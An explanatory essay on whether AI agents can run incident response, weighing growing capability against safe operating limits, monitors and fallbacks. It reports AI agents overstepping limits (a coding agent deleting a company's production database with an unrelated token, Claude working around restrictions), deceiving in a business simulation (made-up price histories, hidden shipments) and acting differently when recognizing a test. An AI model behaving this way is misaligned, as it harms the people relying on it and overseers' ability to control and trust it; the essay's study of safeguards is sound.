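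Speed is easy to measure because software records it, but a person has to check whether a diagnosis was right. Yildiz says iLert's customers seldom click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, even when prompted. Google, whose agents also investigate first and need human approval to change anything, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In Google's podcast *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, Haria says the company might have 1,000 incidents a day and that in 99% of them nobody knows what the engineer did to fix the problem. Without that record, Google has no answer to grade the agent against.

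The boldest claims come from Cognition, which sells an agent called Devin. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that it found and repaired every fault in SREGym, a benchmark that recreates real incidents in running systems. At AngelList, a Cognition customer, Devin identified the cause 3.5 times as often as AngelList's own system and handled half of all incidents from start to finish. At Reducto, another customer, it detected a worrying pattern across several alerts and opened an incident long before the usual alarms went off. These results fit Tane's argument, although a vendor chooses which customers to write about.

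### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, gave a theoretical reason to prefer a general agent to a fixed script. His law of requisite variety, from 1956, says that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. Let *D* be the number of possible disturbances, *R* the number of responses, and *O* the number of different outcomes that remain when the controller does its best. If no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, then

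*O* ≥ *D* / *R*.

Suppose an online service can fail in 500 ways and its runbooks contain 50 responses. At least ten outcomes are still possible, and at most one of them is a healthy service. To guarantee a healthy service, the company would need 500 responses, and engineers would have to think of each one in advance.

An agent can put together a response as it works. With 20 basic actions and five steps, it has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. Yildiz cites this flexibility in explaining why iLert chose an agent over automated runbooks. The company began with more than a thousand lines of instructions on how to investigate. It now gives the agent a goal and lets it choose the method.

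Agents can also learn from incidents. After an unfamiliar incident, Amazon's agent drafts new instructions for engineers to review, and Claude keeps a log of past incidents that it reads before each investigation. This weakens the objection that a program contains only what its designers anticipated. But a wrong lesson can mislead every later investigation. Somarouthu says Amazon's software for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending.

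However, Ashby's law only sets a minimum number of responses, and a controller with enough of them may still choose badly. Most of the 3.2 million sequences are useless, and some would take the service down. The law also assumes that different faults need different responses, which is often untrue in practice. Restarting a program or undoing the latest change fixes many different faults, so a short runbook can cover many of them.

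Under the law, a response also counts only if the controller can carry it out. An agent with read-only access can run an enormous variety of queries, but a person still has to act on the results. During a surge of incidents, that person is the bottleneck. A company can remove the bottleneck by letting the agent act alone, but Woods warns that stronger agents do more damage when they are wrong.

### How fast agents are improving

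Proponents can answer that agents are wrong less and less often. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and measures the length of tasks agents can complete, judged by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) said that this length had grown about sixfold in nine months, which amounts to doubling every three and a half months, compared with every six or seven over the long run. Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, stood at nearly five hours, but the margin of error ran from under two hours to over twenty. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. It added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable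 Tasks* (2026).

The measure is a "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

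*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from one task to another. In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon of about two hours, the model always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

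The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

For an organization facing surprises, the choice of tasks matters more. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with all the necessary information and a clear test of success. An on-call engineer, by contrast, works with half-understood systems and with colleagues who remember how those systems got that way. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and METR said in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. The November update added work that requires judgment.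 According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

Results from ordinary work are also lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated using METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

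Reliability is even harder to establish. METR says that measuring a horizon at 99% success would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. With fewer, the test could miss the kind of task that defeats the agent in real use. METR's trend is good evidence that agents' competence boundary is moving outward quickly, at least in software, but it doesn't show what agents do beyond that boundary.

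### What the view predicts

If the capability view is right, organizations that adopt better agents should see fewer escalations and detect trouble earlier, and the failures that remain should be no more severe than before.

Fewer escalations are worth little if each one takes longer. METR argues that, in automation generally, an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, and each intervention will then take more work. A company should therefore track the total hours that people spend on incidents.

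Earlier detection is the easiest prediction to test. A company can leave its old alerts running and record whether the agent or the alert detected each problem first. Tane proposes a different trial, in which an agent investigates a team's noisiest alert for two weeks and the engineers count how often they reached a conclusion that the agent missed. This is a sensible start, but the noisiest alert is usually the most familiar. To learn how the agent handles surprises, the team would have to make the same comparison on failures new to the team.

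The average severity of incidents that reach people can rise even when an agent does no harm. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a month, ten of them severe, and an agent takes over 60 of the minor ones. People now see 40 incidents, and the severe share has risen from 10% to 25%, though there are still ten severe incidents. The company should therefore count severe incidents rather than average the severity of those that reach people. It should also allow for growth in output. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If severe incidents only doubled over the same period, each change would have become safer, but the people who depend on the system would still suffer twice as many.

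## The safe-limits view: define where automation may act and make it stop safely

Proponents of the safe-limits view want engineers to write down the conditions in which automation may operate, monitor those conditions constantly, and build a fallback simple enough to trust. They don't want to wait for an emergency to learn what agents do beyond their competence boundary. These measures also make the organization less dependent on a clever agent or an alert person to recognize trouble.

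Limiting what an agent can do also addresses Woods's warning that stronger agents do more damage when they are wrong. The limit caps the damage from an error, whatever its cause, and can stay in place when the company switches models.

### Operational design domains

Carmakers have developed this approach furthest. The engineering body SAE International uses the term "operational design domain", or ODD, for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. These include the environment, the area, the time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent, according to the definition quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026). A robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of one city, at any hour, except in snow.

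*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes an operational design domain (ODD) in six layers: the road itself, signs and signals, temporary changes to either, moving objects, weather, and digital infrastructure such as network coverage. Temporary changes and moving objects limit automated vehicles most. Engineers can't map next month's roadworks the way they can map a junction.

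The city could write an ODD for its phone line that allows the AI service to take only reports of noise, potholes and towed cars, from callers who mention no danger, on days without a declared emergency. Because this ODD lists permitted calls, it excludes the question about smoke and bottled oxygen, which nobody anticipated and a list of forbidden calls would therefore have missed.

Regulators have begun to require such limits. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft also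 emphasized defining the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring their vehicles on the road, UN News (2026) reports.

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, wants evidence that an AI system works reliably "within its declared operational domain". But Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that the agency gives developers little guidance on how to define that domain.

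### Minimal risk conditions

A car that reaches the edge of its ODD has to do something. SAE's term for the goal is a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The minimal risk maneuver is how the car gets there. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe a sequence that runs roughly like this:

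1. The driving system detects a fault, reaches a limit of its ODD, or gets stuck.
2. It chooses the least risky maneuver available. It may pull onto the shoulder or, if it can't reach one, stop in its lane.
3. The car stays where it is until a self-check, or a person on board or in a control center, confirms that the cause has gone.
4. The car returns to traffic, or somebody arranges to have it removed.

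Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for such a maneuver, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and passengers who interfere with the driving. In brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable people, they worked through five of the reasons using a series of yes-or-no questions. In most of these cases the car could stop safely, but in others it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or in conditions it wasn't designed for. Because this was an exercise on paper, it can reveal gaps in a design but not how often they affect cars on the road.

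### A simple controller behind a complex one

The monitor and the fallback must work even when the main software fails. A common solution is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. Engineers have since applied it to flight control and spacecraft.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one they have proved correct. They allow the fast program to rearrange the items on a list, but not to add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a small checker runs through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the job. The final list is always correct, no matter how bad the fast program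 is.

A moving machine may have no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so a Simplex monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The command goes ahead if it could, and otherwise the simple controller takes over.

Take a car with a complex driving system and a backup that can only brake. The car travels at speed *v*, the backup slows it at a rate *b*, and the monitor checks the road every *τ* seconds. At a steady speed, the complex system may keep control only while the distance *d* to the nearest obstacle satisfies

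*d* > *vτ* + *v*² / (2*b*).

A car traveling at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour) and braking at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the car covers another 10 meters between checks. The monitor must therefore brake once an obstacle is within 50 meters, regardless of why the complex system hasn't slowed down.

With brakes half as strong, the limit would be 90 meters, and the backup would interrupt many harmless approaches. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the main controller can operate only in conditions from which engineers can certify that the backup will recover. They widened that range of conditions by letting a mobile robot switch among several backup controllers, and the robot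 stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

Aircraft makers have long relied on this principle. The Boeing 777 has its own sophisticated control software and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha says the main software should keep the plane within the range of flight the backup can handle.

The complex controller can also be a person. The F-16 fighter's ground collision system compares the jet's projected path with a digital map of the terrain and takes over at the last instant, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In one case described by Air Combat Command, a student pilot lost consciousness in a dive less than four seconds from the ground, and the jet rolled upright and climbed. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots. The monitor would work the same way if an AI agent were flying, though none was flying any of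 these jets.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The model provides the capability, while the monitor sets how much authority the model has at each moment. The monitor can block or change a single action for a small violation, and it hands control to the backup for a serious one. Designers therefore don't have to prove that the model is always right, which nobody knows how to do.

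### Circuit breakers, retry budgets and load shedding

Software engineers use comparable limits to protect online services from overload. Such a service consists of many programs that call one another, so one slow program can soon hold up the rest. (The figures below are invented.)

A circuit breaker sits between a program and another program it depends on. Normally it lets every call through and counts the failures. If 10 of the last 20 calls have failed, it opens, and for the next 30 seconds every call fails immediately or gets a simple substitute, such as a stored answer. Then the breaker lets one test call through. If it succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if not, the breaker stays open for another 30 seconds. With a breaker between the city's phone system and its AI supplier, callers would get the old phone menu whenever the AI stopped responding.

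Programs usually try again when a call fails. This helps with a brief fault but makes an overload worse. If 1,000 requests a second are failing and callers try each one three times, the overloaded program receives 3,000 requests a second. A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of normal traffic. With a budget of 10%, the program receives 1,100 requests a second.

Load shedding means refusing some work early to finish the rest. Suppose a program can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,500. If it accepts them all, the queue grows by 500 a second, and after ten seconds a new request has to wait five seconds. If callers give up after five seconds, the program soon spends all its time on requests they have abandoned. If it immediately turns away 500 a second, it can serve the other 1,000 promptly. It can also choose which to turn away, so the city could send pothole reports to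 a web form and keep the lines open for callers with trouble breathing.

Retries also weaken the checks on an AI agent. Suppose a gate reviews each action an agent proposes, and wrongly admits 5% of the harmful ones. If the agent answers every refusal with another harmful proposal, and the gate's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in *k* tries is

1 − 0.95^*k*.

If a gate that checks a model's proposed actions has a 5% chance of a mistake on each try, the chance of at least one mistake is 40% over ten tries and 92% over 50, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. A limit of three tries would keep it to 14%. Their own solution is for the gate to settle the whole set of permitted actions before it sees any proposal. The chance of a mistake then applies to the set as a whole, and further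 tries don't increase it. They prove that this safety guarantee holds for any model behind the gate, provided that the model can't bypass the gate and the fallback is itself safe. A company could then replace its model without redoing the safety argument.

### Selective prediction

Much automated work consists of judgments, such as whether a payment is fraudulent or a scan shows a tumor. The usual limit for this work is a confidence threshold, since there is no physical quantity, such as braking distance, to measure. In selective prediction, a model acts on a case only if its confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise passes the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the model acts on, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

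Chow worked out the best threshold in 1970, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). The idea is to compare costs. If a mistake costs *e* and passing on a case costs *c*, a model with confidence *p* should act when (1 − *p*) × *e* is less than *c*, or in other words when

*p* > 1 − *c*/*e*.

If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a person's time, the automation should act alone only when it is at least 95% confident. This rule assumes that the confidence figure is accurate and that the person gets the case right. The method can work well. In a 2017 study by Geifman and El-Yaniv, an image classifier answered only the 60% of cases it was most confident about, and its top five guesses included the right label in 98% of those cases.

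Suppose a model receives 1,000 cases a day. It acts on 900, with an error rate of 2%, and abstains on the other 100. If conditions change, the model may become less confident and abstain on 400 cases, or it may stay just as confident and make more mistakes.

| Day | Cases the model acts on | Error rate | Errors | Cases for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 2% | 18 | 100 |
| Confidence falls | 600 | 2% | 12 | 400 |
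| Confidence stays high | 900 | 10% | 90 | 100 |

When confidence falls, the threshold works as intended and errors drop below their usual level, but people receive 400 cases instead of 100. At six minutes each, their work grows from 10 hours to 40, or to 80 if unfamiliar cases take twice as long. A team staffed for 100 cases will reach capacity before midday. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) presents a method that either certifies an error limit or declines to, and makes clear that a system that sends every case to people has not succeeded.

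When the model's confidence stays high, people get their usual 100 cases and the manager sees nothing odd, but the model makes 90 errors instead of 18. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found this problem in selective models tested on increasingly corrupted images and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the images became less like the training data, the thresholds got worse at separating easy cases from hard ones, and the models became "over-confidently wrong".

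Researchers are working on thresholds that stay reliable when conditions change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a method for language models, which vary in how reliably they signal when they are likely to be wrong. The method aims to keep errors below a set rate through a series of changes, but updating the model requires cases with known answers, which somebody has to supply. The guarantee in *Certify or Refuse* assumes that every type of case appeared in the earlier data and that none has become more common by more than a fixed factor. Calls about smoke and bottled oxygen break that assumption. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), no method can guarantee accuracy under every possible change unless it makes assumptions or declines to act on some cases.

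A simpler precaution is to have people check a random sample of the cases the model handled by itself. Suppose they check 50 a day and raise an alarm if they find four or more errors. At an error rate of 2%, they would raise a false alarm on about one day in 55. At 10%, they would catch the problem on the first day three times out of four. The checks would add 50 cases a day for people who already handle 100.

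### Can anyone list all the conditions?

Critics object that no list of conditions is complete. Kröger and Brettin themselves classify some of their triggers as "unconsidered by design", including known hazards that turn out stronger than designers assumed and combinations of events that nobody imagined. Zheng and colleagues point out that even a familiar requirement such as "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until engineers specify the situation, the uncertainty and the assumptions about the surroundings. If the perception software misses a pedestrian, every later check can be logically correct but rely on a false picture of the road.

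The best reply is that good limits don't depend on a list of causes. The braking rule works for a fallen tree, a stalled truck or a sofa, and the F-16's system works whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted. Engineers can often build limits from a few measurable quantities, such as distance, speed, queue length or money spent.

This reply fails when the dangerous situation looks the same to the sensors as a harmless one. Wan and colleagues prove how much that costs. Suppose that acting is safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and let *δ* be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any sensor reading. If *α* is the chance that the gate wrongly allows the action, and *β* is the chance that it wrongly refuses, then

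*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Suppose a car's cameras can barely distinguish a wet road from a flooded underpass, so that *δ* is 0.1. If the gate lets the car through at most 5% of the time when the underpass is flooded, it must also stop the car at least 85% of the time when the road is merely wet. A stricter threshold can't fix this, so the engineers have to add a better sensor or keep the car out of underpasses when it rains.

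The city's phone line has the same problem, because a caller who reports a smell of smoke may have a trivial complaint or an emergency. The service can easily get better information by asking every caller whether anyone is in danger or having trouble breathing.

### When stopping is dangerous

Another objection is that stopping can be the wrong thing to do. A minimal risk condition is only the least risky state the car can reach, and that risk may still be unacceptable, for instance if the car stops in the lane of a busy highway. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under their assumptions, braking this way was unsafe.

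A stopped car can also endanger people who are nowhere near it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026 a car that had stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. The collection includes only reported incidents and doesn't count the crashes that stopping prevented, so it can't show whether stopping does more harm than good.

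Supporters of safe limits reply that automation should operate only where it can also stop safely. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should stay out of places where it could drive well but could not stop at an acceptable risk. After robotaxis blocked San Francisco streets during a power outage, Smith argued in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that SAE should set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not might then fail to meet that standard.

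Brettin and colleagues apply the rule to remote driving. Suppose a car reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote driver, but the connection fails halfway through. The remote driver can no longer steer, and the car's own system wasn't designed for the site. They would therefore allow remote driving only where a dedicated system on the car can bring it to an adequate stop without help. One of them works for the remote-driving company Vay, which would have to accept this restriction. It means a smaller service area, which a company under pressure to grow may not want.

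Some machines can't simply stop, so their fallback has to be more active. In December 2025, a twin-engine plane lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet, and its Garmin Autoland system switched on. According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, the two pilots were conscious but chose to monitor the system rather than turn it off, and Autoland landed the plane safely near Denver. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that, according to the company, this was the system's first use in an emergency. No AI agent caused the emergency. Autoland is far more complicated than a brake, but it has one narrow task that engineers can test thoroughly in advance.

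Someone also has to deal with the machine after it stops. Kröger and Brettin found that European rules require confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone before a car drives on, but don't specify what to do if the fault persists. The fallback therefore depends on people being available, and a single event can stop many cars at once.

Having the city's phone service stop taking calls wouldn't damage the system, but it may endanger the neighbor on bottled oxygen. A safe fallback would play the fire department's advice about smoke, tell anyone with trouble breathing to call 911, and take the other callers' numbers so staff can call them back.

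## Do AI agents stop, decline or do damage at their limits?

An AI agent that reaches the limit of its competence can behave in three ways. It can stop and ask a person. It can carry on with gradually worsening results, which gives people time to notice. Or it can act wrongly with the same confidence as when it acts correctly. Suppose the city let its phone service close cases as well as open them. When callers ask about smoke and bottled oxygen, the service might pass the calls to staff, take longer over each call and get more of them slightly wrong, or close every case as a duplicate odor complaint.

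The capability view implies that better agents will ask for help more reliably and do damage less often. Average scores can't settle whether this is true. METR's curve shows success falling smoothly as tasks get longer, but it averages over many tasks. It would be smooth even if each failure were sudden and complete, as long as failures slowly became more common as tasks got longer. The curve also doesn't show what the agent does on the tasks it fails, which the people in reserve need to know.

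### How well agents predict their own success

To stop at the right moment, an agent has to recognize that it will probably fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models can predict their own success in three experiments. In the first, they asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had the models attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve.

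Most models were still better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could solve from tasks they couldn't. The measure is the probability that a model gives a higher estimated chance of success to a task it can solve than to one it can't, where 0.5 is guessing. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models improved as they became more capable.

Next, the researchers made failure costly. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for a programming task that it had a 50% chance of being able to solve. It could decline the job, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. With a chance of success *p*, accepting a job earns on average

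*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 dollars,

so a model should accept only when *p* is above one half. A model that accepts everything breaks even, and one that knows exactly what it can do makes 50 cents per offer. The models chose sensibly given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they took jobs they should have declined. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures. By the fifth offer it was accepting only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly nothing. Every model still expected to succeed more than half the time at the end.

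The last experiment came closest to an agent's ordinary work. Ten models tried to fix problems in real software, with up to 70 actions per task, and estimated their chance of success after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although Barkan and his coauthors had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

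Agents can be just as wrong about work they have finished. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports a case in which agents using Google's Gemini estimated a 77% chance that they had succeeded, but their actual success rate was 22%. A company that told such an agent to ask for help whenever its confidence fell below 70% might seldom get a request, even though most of the agent's attempts failed. Adversarial prompting, which asks an agent to look for faults in its own work, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

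The newest models that Barkan and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are about a year old, and today's agents may judge themselves better. But the results show that an agent can get much better at its work without getting much better at judging when to stop.

### Questions that have no answer

A simpler test is to ask a model something it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) gave 20 leading models questions from 20 datasets. Some questions left out necessary information, some rested on a false premise, and some had answers that nobody knows. A good model would decline to give a definite answer to these. Larger models were hardly better at declining than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, which that training covers. One possible reason is that the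 training rewards correct final answers, and "nobody can answer this" is seldom the correct answer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't decline to answer the unsolvable ones. This is encouraging for the capability view, because developers may find it easier to teach a model to report a problem it already detects than to teach it to detect one. The paper proposes a method for teaching models to report these problems.

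### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Google, contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four, and those in each group require the same skill and differ only in details such as names, wording or layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools.

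The researchers wanted to know how often a model gets a whole group right every time. If it answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four attempts picked from those six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third, so a single slip costs a lot. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the chance that all 16 attempts succeed.

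| Model | One attempt correct | All 16 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single attempt but 29 points behind when every attempt has to succeed. The small, fast models, which a company might choose for a busy phone line, do much worse.

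Opus 5.5 answers most questions correctly every time and fails repeatedly on a few. It therefore gets all 16 right much more often than the 23% expected if each attempt had an independent 91.2% chance of being correct. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from questions on which its answers varied.

It is also hard to guess which questions a model will fail. Each of the 12 best models failed at least once in some groups of four questions. In 61% to 85% of those groups, all the failures were on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A model can therefore fail one question and reliably answer others that look almost the same to a person. If the city tests its service on one question about smoke, it learns little about how the service will handle a slightly different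 one.

Most of the wrong answers came without a clear warning. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong attempts. Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody counted how often the models hedge when they are right, so doubt may not be a useful sign of error. In 8% of wrong attempts, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the changed detail.

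A surge can also lower reliability indirectly, because a company might reduce its models' reasoning at busy times to get faster and cheaper answers. With reasoning set low, GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models were 18 to 20 percentage points less likely to get all 16 attempts in a group right, although some models barely changed. They still got at least one attempt right in almost every group, so a manager who tried a few questions might not notice the decline.

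The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and a phone service doesn't involve images. The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people got 91% of the original questions in each group right, a smaller share than the best models got on a single attempt, and Kelly and colleagues didn't ask them to answer six times.

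### A simulated year in business

A business simulation should show whether agents wear out over long periods of work. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and restocks the machine over 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The simulation ends early if the model fails to pay a $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

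By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance at the end of Vending-Bench's simulated year, $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second, with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Grok 4.7 ($10,537) and its own predecessor, Claude Opus 5 ($11,182). The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, so long duration alone no longer seems to make the strongest agents perform worse at this kind of work.

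Caution can also hurt an agent's performance. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a vending-machine benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recognized the benchmark and treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its suspicions were partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. But a model that recognizes a test may act differently in a real shop, which limits what any simulation can show.

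The final balance also leaves out harm to others. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments, yet all three would seem to be doing well to an owner who saw only the accounts.

Andon Labs has also let agents start real businesses. According to the site for its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, several of these businesses, including one that prints funeral programs, have made no more than four sales and lost $18 to $503. They are failing slowly and losing little money, but a new business with hardly any customers has little to lose, unlike an established company that gives an agent access to its systems.

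### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted its main database in nine seconds. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this account:

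1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into login details that didn't match.
2. Without asking anybody, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. To do this it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
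4. The token also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held PocketOS's live data.

The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

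Crane wrote this about 30 hours after the deletion, when he believed the newer data might be gone for good. Railway then recovered it, as Crane confirmed on April 27 in a message that Tom's Hardware quoted. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Each had a reason to blame the other side, but they agree on what the agent did.

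Several weaknesses made the deletion possible. The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands on the code unless the user asked, but nothing enforced them. A token with far too many permissions was stored in an ordinary file. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the older API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that API.

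When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what led to its action. The explanation does fit Woods's warning about machines that act on a wrong picture of the world.

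The agent was skilled enough to find a token, work out which command would delete the volume and run it. It did this to get past an obstacle that a person could have cleared up with one question. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar cases from the company's own testing and work, in which Claude worked around a restriction, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee.

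### Hochstein's prediction

Lorin Hochstein, the software engineer who replied to Tane, expects much worse incidents than this. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will repair many failures by themselves, which will require companies to let them change running systems without approval. When a failure eventually proves too complex for the agents, Tane expects them to call a person, but Hochstein worries that they will try to repair it and make it worse.

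People would then come in late, because the agents called them or because somebody noticed that repairs kept failing. They would have to understand the original fault, everything the agents had changed since, and whatever the agents were still doing. Hochstein can imagine engineers working against agents that keep attempting repairs.

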